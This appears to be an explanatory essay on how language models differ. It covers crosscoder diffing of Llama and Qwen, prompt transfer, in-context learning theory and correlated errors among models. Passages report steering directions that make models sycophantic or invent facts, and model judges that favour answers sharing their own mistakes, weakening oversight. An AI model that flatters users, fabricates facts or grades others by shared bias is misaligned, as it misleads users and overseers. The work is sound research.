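h_B(x) ≈ Σ_i s_i(x) · v_i

Here s_i(x) is the strength of feature i on text x, and this strength is the same for both models. The feature's direction is u_i in model A and v_i in model B. If a feature for riverbanks has strength 2 on "The bank was steep", it adds 2u_i to the reconstruction of A's activations and 2v_i to the reconstruction of B's. The two directions can have different numbers of entries, so the models don't need the same design.

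The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two directions:

R_i = ‖u_i‖ / (‖u_i‖ + ‖v_i‖)

If both directions have length 3, R_i is 0.5, and the feature is shared. If the lengths are 3 and 0.1, R_i is 0.97, and the feature hardly contributes to model B. A value near 1 therefore suggests that only A has the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that only B has it.

### False "chat-only" features

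Researchers first used crosscoders to compare base models with their post-trained versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. With their first crosscoder, they found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of these were also in the base model.

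The cause was the penalty that kept the number of active features low. For each feature, the penalty was λ · s_i(x) · (‖u_i‖ + ‖v_i‖), where λ sets its strength. This penalty can fail in two ways.

One source of error is the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which can shrink the reconstruction of a weak concept to zero. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount y. Training minimizes (c − y)² + λy, which is lowest at y = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model is reconstructed as 2.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The feature's relative norm then makes it look exclusive to the chat model, although both models have the concept.

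The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. A shared feature with strength 2 and two directions of length 1 adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. Two separate features add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the penalty is the same whether or not the concept is split.

Minder and colleagues detected both problems by checking how well each chat-only direction explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of active features per token and doesn't penalize their strength. Splitting a concept in two now uses up two of those active features instead of one. Most of the false features disappeared, and this crosscoder found more real ones.

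Some of the concepts that really are specific to one model are easy to interpret. One responds strongly to the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not at all to the statement that it is in Paris. Another responds more to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Many are most active on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, which rarely appear in a base model's training data.

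To test whether the features affect what the model writes, the team fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model. The predictions then differed from the chat model's usual ones, especially near the start of a reply. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features removed 50 percent of this difference, measured as KL divergence, over the first tokens of the reply. Adding the other half removed 6 percent.

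Over whole replies, however, the crosscoder's reconstruction closed only about 60 percent of the gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed about as much. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, closed 88 percent of the gap with a simpler method. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference. But subtraction makes sense only if the two models' activations share coordinates, as those of a base model and its chat version largely do.

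None of these methods can show whether post-training created a concept or only made an existing one respond to new texts. A model's output may change even when little of the underlying computation is new. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) modeled how a base model's computation changed after training on long chains of reasoning. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 2.5 percent of the learned features. Removing those features cut the length of replies by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four tests. But the hesitation depended largely on computation that the base model already performed.

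### Reserving features for each model

Ordinary crosscoders also make the opposite mistake and miss features that really are exclusive. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each model that uses it and adds 2 to the penalty for each. An exclusive feature then has a net benefit of 3 and a shared one has a net benefit of 6, though each takes up one place on the list. Real models have more concepts than the list has places, so shared features crowd out exclusive ones. The exclusive features that remain tend to combine several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

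Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that pairs the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation". A reader of this dictionary would not learn that English has no exact equivalent.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addressed this with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the list into three parts before training: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. A feature in the first part has no direction in model B, so its relative norm is exactly 1, and being useful to B gives it no advantage in training. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on the same two models, even the 500 features most biased towards one of them had an average relative norm of 0.89.

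The researchers first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, such as shared concepts that it listed as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety checks, because people can examine and reject false positives but can't examine features that the method missed.

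### Llama against Qwen

They then compared two assistants of similar size from different companies, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5 percent reserved for each model. It was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats.

Different tokenizers make it harder to pair the activations. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads it as "198" and "9", their second tokens don't correspond. The researchers' program compares the text of the two current tokens and, if they differ, adds tokens to the shorter side until the text matches. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each side, because by that point both models have read the same text. In this example, it pairs "1989" with "9". The program aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts from start to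 finish. The failures mostly involved unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji.

Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's foreign lending. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries. To test what a feature does, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations at every token. A multiple of 1 corresponds to the feature's strongest natural activation in the training data, and a negative multiple suppresses the feature.

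| Feature | Prompt asks about | Usual reply | Feature lowered | Feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | The significance of June 4th, 1989 in China | Declines to answer | Describes the protests, the use of the military and civilian casualties | Says the government aimed at stability and national unity |
| Party alignment (Qwen) | Hong Kong's democratic status | Gives the government's position | Describes limits on candidates and prosecutions of critics | Gives the government's position and praises the National Security Law |
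| American exceptionalism (Llama) | The nation at the "pinnacle of human achievement" | Lists Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada | No clear effect | Puts the United States first in one field after another |

These replies link a difference in representation to a difference in text, because only one direction in the activations changes while the prompt and the weights stay the same. Across 30 prompts about China, raising Qwen's feature made the replies more favorable to the Party and lowering it made them less so, while steering it in Llama had almost no effect. The American feature affected Llama but not Qwen.

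Strong steering has cruder effects. When the American feature was raised to five times its natural maximum and Llama was asked to describe Italy, it described the United States and soon repeated the same phrases about the country's military and economy. Such replies show what a feature promotes, but not how much it contributes to the model's ordinary answers. Lowering Qwen's feature gives better evidence of that contribution, because Qwen then answered a question it normally refuses.

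### Carrying a trait from Llama to Qwen

We can also test the shared features on the list, since each pairs a direction in Llama with one in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. They found this direction without the crosscoder, and no single feature matched it well, with the closest having a cosine similarity of 0.38.

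They took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the sycophancy direction and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by similarity:

v = Σ_i w_i · v_i / Σ_i w_i

Here w_i is the similarity of feature i. Adding v to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. A direction for making things up also worked in both models, causing them to invent Nobel Prize winners.

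If the pairs had been arbitrary, a mixture of ten of them would probably not have produced the same trait, so this is good evidence that the two models share some structure, even though different companies trained them. But the evidence consists of sample replies, and it doesn't show that the models represent sycophancy identically. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that such a transfer tests only what a direction does in the second model.

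### What "exclusive" means

To check whether features were really exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with its translation, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a high score means the feature transferred poorly. All the political features described above got the maximum score of 5, though a failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one.

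But so did a Llama feature for hiking trails and a Qwen feature for calculating leap years, and Qwen can surely write about hiking. A Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about island resorts, but its translation made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". The map evidently failed to produce a useful direction, which is little evidence about whether Qwen represents islands. A high score therefore means only that this linear map found no equivalent. The other model might encode the concept across several directions, in another layer or in a form that no linear map can capture.

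The list of exclusive features also contains many that look shared. Both models' reserved parts include features for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to get around safety rules, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behavior through different mechanisms. The crosscoder may instead have failed to match features that the models share.

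The number of exclusive features can't show how different two models are, because the researchers set it in advance. The crosscoder reserves about 6,550 features for each model however much the models differ. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, describes a useful control, a second crosscoder trained as a baseline. The real crosscoder's results count only if it finds at least twice as many specific features as the baseline.

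Few of the reserved features matter for behavior. Qwen had 5,129 that were active and had a clear description, and Llama had 4,133, too many to check by hand. Claude picked out 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as possibly important, mostly for general safety reasons. Its instructions asked about harmful content, so it could easily have missed harmless differences in style or knowledge. Claude also wrote the descriptions and rated the steered replies. The researchers compared 25 of its similarity ratings with their own judgment.

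The results also vary between training runs. In five runs with different seeds or numbers of reserved places, the Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times, but the separate Hong Kong and Taiwan features appeared twice each. Even a feature that appears every time may not affect behavior. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a Qwen model with a version trained further on mathematics. The features that seemed specific to one version were stable across seeds, but the effect of removing them was not detectably more specific to the task than that of a random control of the same size.

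Jiralerspong and Bricken expected political differences between Llama and Qwen because of earlier research. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a feature in the OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Raising it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Lowering it made the model attempt song lyrics, but it mostly invented them, so the feature controlled the refusal and not the model's memory of the lyrics.

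Reading the models' answers may reveal many of the same differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model asked to describe how two models' outputs differ did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. But features also let researchers test what causes a difference, by raising or lowering a feature and seeing whether the text changes.

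Even then, the test doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well be able to recognize or imitate Party rhetoric, and Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. The method also doesn't show where such a direction came from. A developer may have trained the behavior deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from its training text.

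## In what sense do two models understand a task differently?

If two models understood a task the same way, we would expect the same wordings of the task to work well for both. In an early experiment, EleutherAI tried a range of prompts for labeling the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The table covers three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and two GPT-Neo models.

| Model | Mean accuracy over the prompts | Standard deviation |
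|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 51.9% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 69.4% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-3 Curie | 67.4% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | 63.0% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | 56.5% | 6.8 points |

Wording clearly mattered, but there was "basically no correlation" between which prompts worked best for one model and which worked best for another. The post describes this as a surprise, because the expectation had been that similar prompts would work best for models trained on similar text, and that some prompts would be better for every model.

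The evidence is thin because it comes from one task and five models. The author also tried GPT-2 models, but they did too badly for their results to be useful. Ada's average is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two labels. A model that is mostly guessing does better on some prompts than others largely by chance, so setting Ada aside leaves only four models to compare.

### Do good prompts carry over to other models?

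The closest recent repeat is *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), which tested 58 prompts on six models. Each prompt asked the model to score a scientific article's quality from its title and abstract. A prompt worked well if the model's scores ranked 2,780 articles much as an expert had. The correlation between how well the prompts worked for one model and how well they worked for another ranged from −0.68 to 0.52 across the 15 pairs of models, and averaged about 0.14.

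The figure was lowest for Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 mini. Mentioning that the score was "based on the title and abstract" made Gemma's rankings worse and GPT's better, while inviting fractional scores had the opposite effects. The figure was highest for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, for which the choice of prompt made little difference anyway. These results again come from a single task, and one person gave all the expert scores.

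*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how strongly each of 100 adjectives in a prompt affected five models' accuracy on exam questions. The rankings of the adjectives were nearly uncorrelated between developers, but correlated at 0.44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini. However, the effects were so small that much of the apparent disagreement could be noise. For example, "academic" lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 0.6 points, which is fewer than two of the 285 questions, and raised it by 0.9 points when the instruction came at the end of the prompt.

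Prompts can carry over much better between models in the same family. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ranked system prompts by how well each Qwen2.5 model performed with them. The rank correlation between any two models with 3 to 32 billion weights was 0.53 to 0.70, but between these models and the 1.5-billion-weight model it was only 0.25 to 0.31.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used search programs to find better chess-puzzle prompts for each of several language models. They then tried seven of these prompts on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 prompt-model pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

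The prompt optimized for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a much weaker player, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5 to 17.6 percent, more than the prompts optimized for DeepSeek did. Jev picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it couldn't benefit from instructions about the format of an answer. That may be why its prompt worked so well on other models, though Lesort and colleagues didn't test this.

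Results on other tasks also vary:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4 percent in accuracy when system prompts optimized for one model went to another, on a test of whether one statement follows from another.
- In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), prompts for creative writing also helped two larger models. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, they gave only about two thirds of the gain in variety that its own prompts gave.
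- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a program that cut the examples in a prompt to the minimum one model needed. The shortened prompts usually worked for other models too, but at temperature zero those from one Qwen model worked for none of the other five.

Scoring can exaggerate all of these differences. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) finds that rigid scoring programs often mark correct answers as wrong, and that results are much more stable across prompts when a language model judges the answers. A model can therefore score badly with a prompt only because the prompt leads it to phrase correct answers in a way the scoring program doesn't recognize.

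EleutherAI's result therefore holds in a weaker form. Models from different developers don't agree much on which prompts are best, but the correlation isn't always near zero, and larger models from the same family can agree fairly well.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

The same wording can suit one model and not another because a prompt rarely settles what kind of text it belongs to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat a model's prediction as an average over the possibilities. With a separate term for each one, it is

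p(y | x) = Σ_t p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

Here x is the prompt, y is a continuation, and t is a reading of the prompt, meaning a task or subject that the text might be about. The weight of a reading, p(t | x), is proportional to p(t) · p(x | t), which is how common such texts are multiplied by how likely they are to contain this prompt. According to the Stanford AI Lab, every part of a prompt, including its formatting, can provide evidence about which reading is right. Two prompts with the same meaning can therefore favor different readings.

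"The bank was" can be about money or about a river. Suppose models A and B both give "closed" a probability of 0.8 and "robbed" 0.2 in texts about money, and both give "steep" a probability of 1 in texts about rivers. The models differ only in how much probability they assign to each reading.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the money reading | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the river reading | 0.25 | 0.75 |
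| "closed" | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
| "robbed" | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| "steep" | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |

These are the probabilities from the first section. The difference of 0.79 bits comes entirely from the weights, because the models' probabilities for each word have the same ratio as their weights for that word's reading. If some words fitted both readings, the models' word probabilities would differ less than their weights do.

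Xie and colleagues use the formula to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples when nobody trained it to do so. They give GPT-3 a prompt of three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The most probable next word is "Polish". In their explanation, the model has learned from short biographies, which often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and the examples indicate that pattern.

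After n examples, the weight of a wrong reading relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n · r), where r is the average, per example, of the logarithm of p(examples | wrong reading) / p(examples | right reading). If r stays below zero, the wrong reading's relative weight approaches zero as examples accumulate. But a prompt that strings separate examples together is an odd text, since a biography of Einstein wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each example to provide enough evidence to outweigh this oddity.

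The proof also assumes artificial documents with a simple hidden structure, and a model that has learned their probabilities perfectly. Two such models trained on the same documents would make the same predictions, so in this framework, differences between real models must come from different training text or imperfect learning. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, larger networks also made better use of examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, so size may affect how well a model infers the task.

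Real language models may not follow the formula closely. If a learner that obeys Bayes' rule samples the next example from its own predictions, adding that example shouldn't change its later predictions on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) mentions evidence that language models violate this property.

The formula is also too flexible to explain a single set of probabilities. We could instead give A and B equal weights for the two readings and say that they disagree about which words follow under each one. To choose between these descriptions, we have to change the prompt.

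### Misreading a prompt or lacking a skill

Suppose we put "We walked down to the river." before "The bank was", and both models give that sentence 50 times as high a probability in a text about a river as in one about money. Model A's odds for the river reading rise from 1:3 to 50:3, and model B's from 3:1 to 150:1. The probability of "steep" becomes 0.94 in A and 0.99 in B. The KL divergence between their predictions falls from 0.79 to 0.10 bits, so the added sentence removes most of the difference.

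Now suppose a third model gives "steep" a probability of only 0.4 even in texts that are clearly about rivers. Adding more sentences about rivers would leave the probability near 0.4, because the model lacks part of the skill. A clearer prompt can therefore show whether a model misread the original prompt or lacks skill, as long as the added text doesn't teach the skill.

Translation meets that condition, because nobody can learn French from a few dozen pairs of sentences. The GPT-3 paper reported that such examples improved GPT-3's translations. A blogger called janus found that when GPT-3 failed without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all, and had written a blank line or another French phrase instead. Suppose a model scores 40 when it attempts a translation and zero when it doesn't. If it attempts half of them, its average is 20. If examples raise the share of attempts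 to 95 percent, the average rises to 38, although the translations it attempts are no better than before.

Janus found that more examples didn't help once a prompt made the task clear. A single example was sometimes worse than none, because GPT-3 responded as if the example's content mattered for the new sentence.

### Do prompts reveal ability?

These experiments became part of a debate about what prompts can measure. Another blogger, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argues that a prompt tests both whether a model can work out what the task is and whether it can do it. Larger models tend to improve at both, but people usually credit the whole gain in score to skill at the task, so they overestimate how much that skill grows with size.

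A prompt can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Developers train a base model to predict text, including the mistakes writers make. If a prompt looks like the work of a confused student, a wrong answer may be the best prediction.

So nostalgebraist preferred tests that fine-tune a model on the task, which leaves no doubt about what the task is. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts brought out, or the extra weights had added very little. As nostalgebraist points out, adjusting only the constants in a network can work about as well as adjusting all the weights. This suggests that much of the skill was there before fine-tuning, which partly answers the objection that fine-tuning teaches new skills.

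In reply, janus agreed with much of this but argued that people who work with a model directly often understand it better than those who only read test scores. For example, janus gave GPT-3 lists of five whole numbers to sort. It sorted 28 percent correctly after a plain description of the task, 50 percent after ten examples and 76 percent when the prompt looked like documentation for Python code. Because the code prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort short lists but could not always use that ability.

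nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting procedure at all. It might instead combine compressed memories of many programming tutorials with short sorted lists, and a prompt that looks like code would draw on more of them. Accuracy on lists of five numbers fits both explanations. Longer lists or unfamiliar kinds of items would be a better test, because a general procedure should still work on them.

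The disagreement shows a limit of dividing failures into misreadings of the task and lack of skill. In the formula, p(y | x, t) still depends on the prompt x, so a model's skill can vary with the wording even when the task is clear. The debate was about GPT-3 and similar models, and later models have disproved nostalgebraist's forecast that better abstract reasoning would achieve little.

### How post-training narrows the readings

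A base model treats an instruction as the start of a document. It might follow "List three causes of the First World War" with another exam question, because such lines often appear in exam papers. According to janus, GPT-3's base versions responded chaotically to most one-line instructions, while the versions OpenAI had trained to follow instructions usually attempted the task. In the formula's terms, post-training greatly increases the weight of the reading in which someone has made a request and a helpful reply comes next.

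This settles that a request needs a reply, but not what kind of reply. The user may want a short or detailed answer, and strict or generous scores. Developers use different examples in post-training, so their assistants may make different assumptions about what the user wants. This may partly explain why Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, both post-trained, did best with nearly opposite prompts.

Prompts can also affect models differently when there is no task to misread. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had six small models repeatedly add their most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as input, and measured the share of 96 random starts that ended with one token repeating forever. Vera Zúñiga then put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the input at every step. The share of starts ending in such repetition rose in two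 models and fell in four. In one model it rose from 21 to 98 percent, and in another it fell from 56 percent to zero.

In one pair of models, training to follow instructions raised the score on a test of that ability by 60.5 points but didn't change the broad pattern of the repetitions. These repetitions followed inputs of only two tokens. With 16 tokens, four of the six models no longer ended in such repetition, so the result is weak evidence about how models respond to ordinary prompts.

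### Behavior, processing and content

The claim that two models understand a task differently can be about their behavior, their internal processing or the content of their representations, and each version of the claim needs its own kind of evidence.

Two models differ in **behavior** if their answers differ systematically over many cases, including cases where the prompt is clear. Next-token probabilities, test answers and experiments with reworded prompts can all show such differences. Models A and B behave very differently after "The bank was" but almost identically once the text mentions a river. They have different defaults for the ambiguous prompt, but they have learned nearly the same things about what people write about rivers.

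The choice of cases matters too. In Chan and colleagues' questions about countries, choosing the more familiar name and comparing areas lead to different answers only when the more familiar country is the smaller one.

Two models **process a task differently** if they take different steps, even if they reach the same answer. The evidence has to come from studying the models' activations, as the comparisons of representations described earlier do, and from experiments that alter the activations and check how the output changes.

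**Content.** Philosophers also ask what an internal state is about, and similar activations don't settle this. Landau and Keren explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say the state represents dogs and the horse causes an error. But the state's causes fit equally well with it representing "a dog, or a horse in poor light".

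The same problem arises for a feature that responds to riverbanks and occasionally to snowbanks. It might represent riverbanks and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent both kinds of bank. Finding a feature with the same pattern in a second model doesn't help, because that feature could also be interpreted either way.

One response is that content depends on function. According to teleosemantics, a state represents whatever its function is to track, and it is in error when anything else sets it off. In classic versions, evolution determines that function. A standard objection is Donald Davidson's "Swampman", in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a living person. The copy works just as the person does, but it has no evolutionary history, so on this theory its thoughts would be about nothing.

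Language models have no evolutionary history, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution, provided that a state plays a stable part in the system's success. Training might meet this condition. What a state represents also depends on how later parts of the system use it.

On this view, researchers would have to find the state, show what it helps the model get right and say what would count as an error. Suppose a state in one model helps predict words about the shape of land, while a similar state in another helps predict the leisurely style of walking guides. Both make "steep" more likely in most texts about riverbanks. Researchers could tell the two states apart by using a police report about a body on a riverbank, because it mentions the land but isn't written like a walking guide.

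Steering experiments such as those on Llama and Qwen provide part of this evidence, because they show how a direction affects later text. They don't show when it would be a mistake for that direction to be active. It is also unclear whether a model's states are about rivers or only about text that mentions them, since a base model is trained only to predict text.

### Is "understanding" the wrong word?

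Some people think none of these senses justifies the word "understand". After reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist found it hard to say that a model had any definite capability, because the same model would get a fact right, then wrong, then right again. A person who gets half the questions on a math test wrong has probably forgotten some methods or become tired, but a model may fail because of small details of wording, for no visible reason, or because one early mistake makes further mistakes the most likely continuation.

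On this view, the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, doesn't suit language models. Models A and B would have different probabilities of success and failure, and saying that they understand a prompt differently would add nothing. janus agreed that GPT-3 seemed to have no unified core, but expected this to change in larger models.

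Yet nostalgebraist did count some of GPT-3's abilities as real. Its command of English syntax qualified because it was reliable in almost every context, while its sorting of lists did not because it depended so heavily on the prompt. By that standard, understanding is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it by how consistently a model performs when the prompt is reworded. They can test in a similar way whether A and B read "The bank was" differently. If that explains why their continuations differ, the two models should give nearly the same probabilities once the sentence mentions the river. This could be true even if neither model understands rivers as a person does.

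## When several models agree, is the answer more likely to be right?

If three models give the same answer to a factual question, it is more likely to be right than if only one had given it. How much more likely depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. All three are right on 51.2 percent of the questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8 percent (0.2³), so when they agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time.

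Now suppose that a tenth of the questions mislead all three models, and that on the rest each model is independently wrong one time in nine. Each model is still right 80 percent of the time, but all three are wrong on about 10 percent of the questions, and a unanimous answer is right only 86 percent of the time. If the three were copies of one model, a unanimous answer would be right 80 percent of the time, no more often than a single model's answer.

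### How many votes is a panel worth?

To measure how far two models share mistakes, write 1 for each question a model gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. The correlation between the two lists, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models miss exactly the same questions. If n models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. An average of m independent errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

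n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine models with ρ = 0.4 are worth 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. As the panel grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a huge panel is worth no more than 2.5 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common choice among 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1 percent) were wrong. Independent models of this accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

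The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The best single model reached 71.8 percent, and on two similar tests it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some questions are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too, but the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

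The formula assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated. In Kohli's panel, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't need this assumption gave nearly the same result (2.16). The formula also uses only correlations between pairs, which don't determine how a whole panel performs. Suppose three models are all wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one is wrong on each remaining quarter, a different one each time. Each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as if they were independent, so ρ is zero. The majority is right 75 percent of the time. If we swap right and wrong throughout, each model's error rate and ρ stay the same, but the majority is right only 25 percent of the time. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, correlations between pairs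 can't determine how often all of them fail together.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Models can also give different wrong answers to the same question, and the disagreement would at least warn the user. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

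| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, when both models were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if they chose among the wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

The last row is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70 percent of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15 percent each, two models that choose independently will pick the same option 53.5 percent of the time when both are wrong. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the models learned a mistake from the same pages. But a tempting option makes agreement just as misleading as a shared source does.

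Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on HELM. On HuggingFace, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these shared traits. On HELM, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, and 74 percent of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate.

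In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. The team then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates for any employer.

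Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy, using a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their score corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is what that probability would be for independent models of equal accuracy. If each question has four options and both models are 90 percent accurate, c_exp is 0.813, so two models that agree on 88 percent of questions score 0.36. Among 130 models, pairs from different developers tended to score higher when the models were more accurate.

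*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes how much of this likeness is unusual. Using data from the same two leaderboards, it reports that the excess correlation shrinks greatly or reverses once the statistical model allows some questions to be harder than others. Two language models will look correlated if both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, even if nothing else connects them. However, difficulty alone doesn't explain why two models choose the same wrong option. Goel and colleagues found that their score was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason the score rises with accuracy.

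### When models judge other models

Developers often use one model, or a panel of them, to grade another model's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of answers from the small Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

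Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes can lead a model to misjudge other models' answers. A judge model that compares answers with its own will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, and reject a right answer if its own is wrong. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones.

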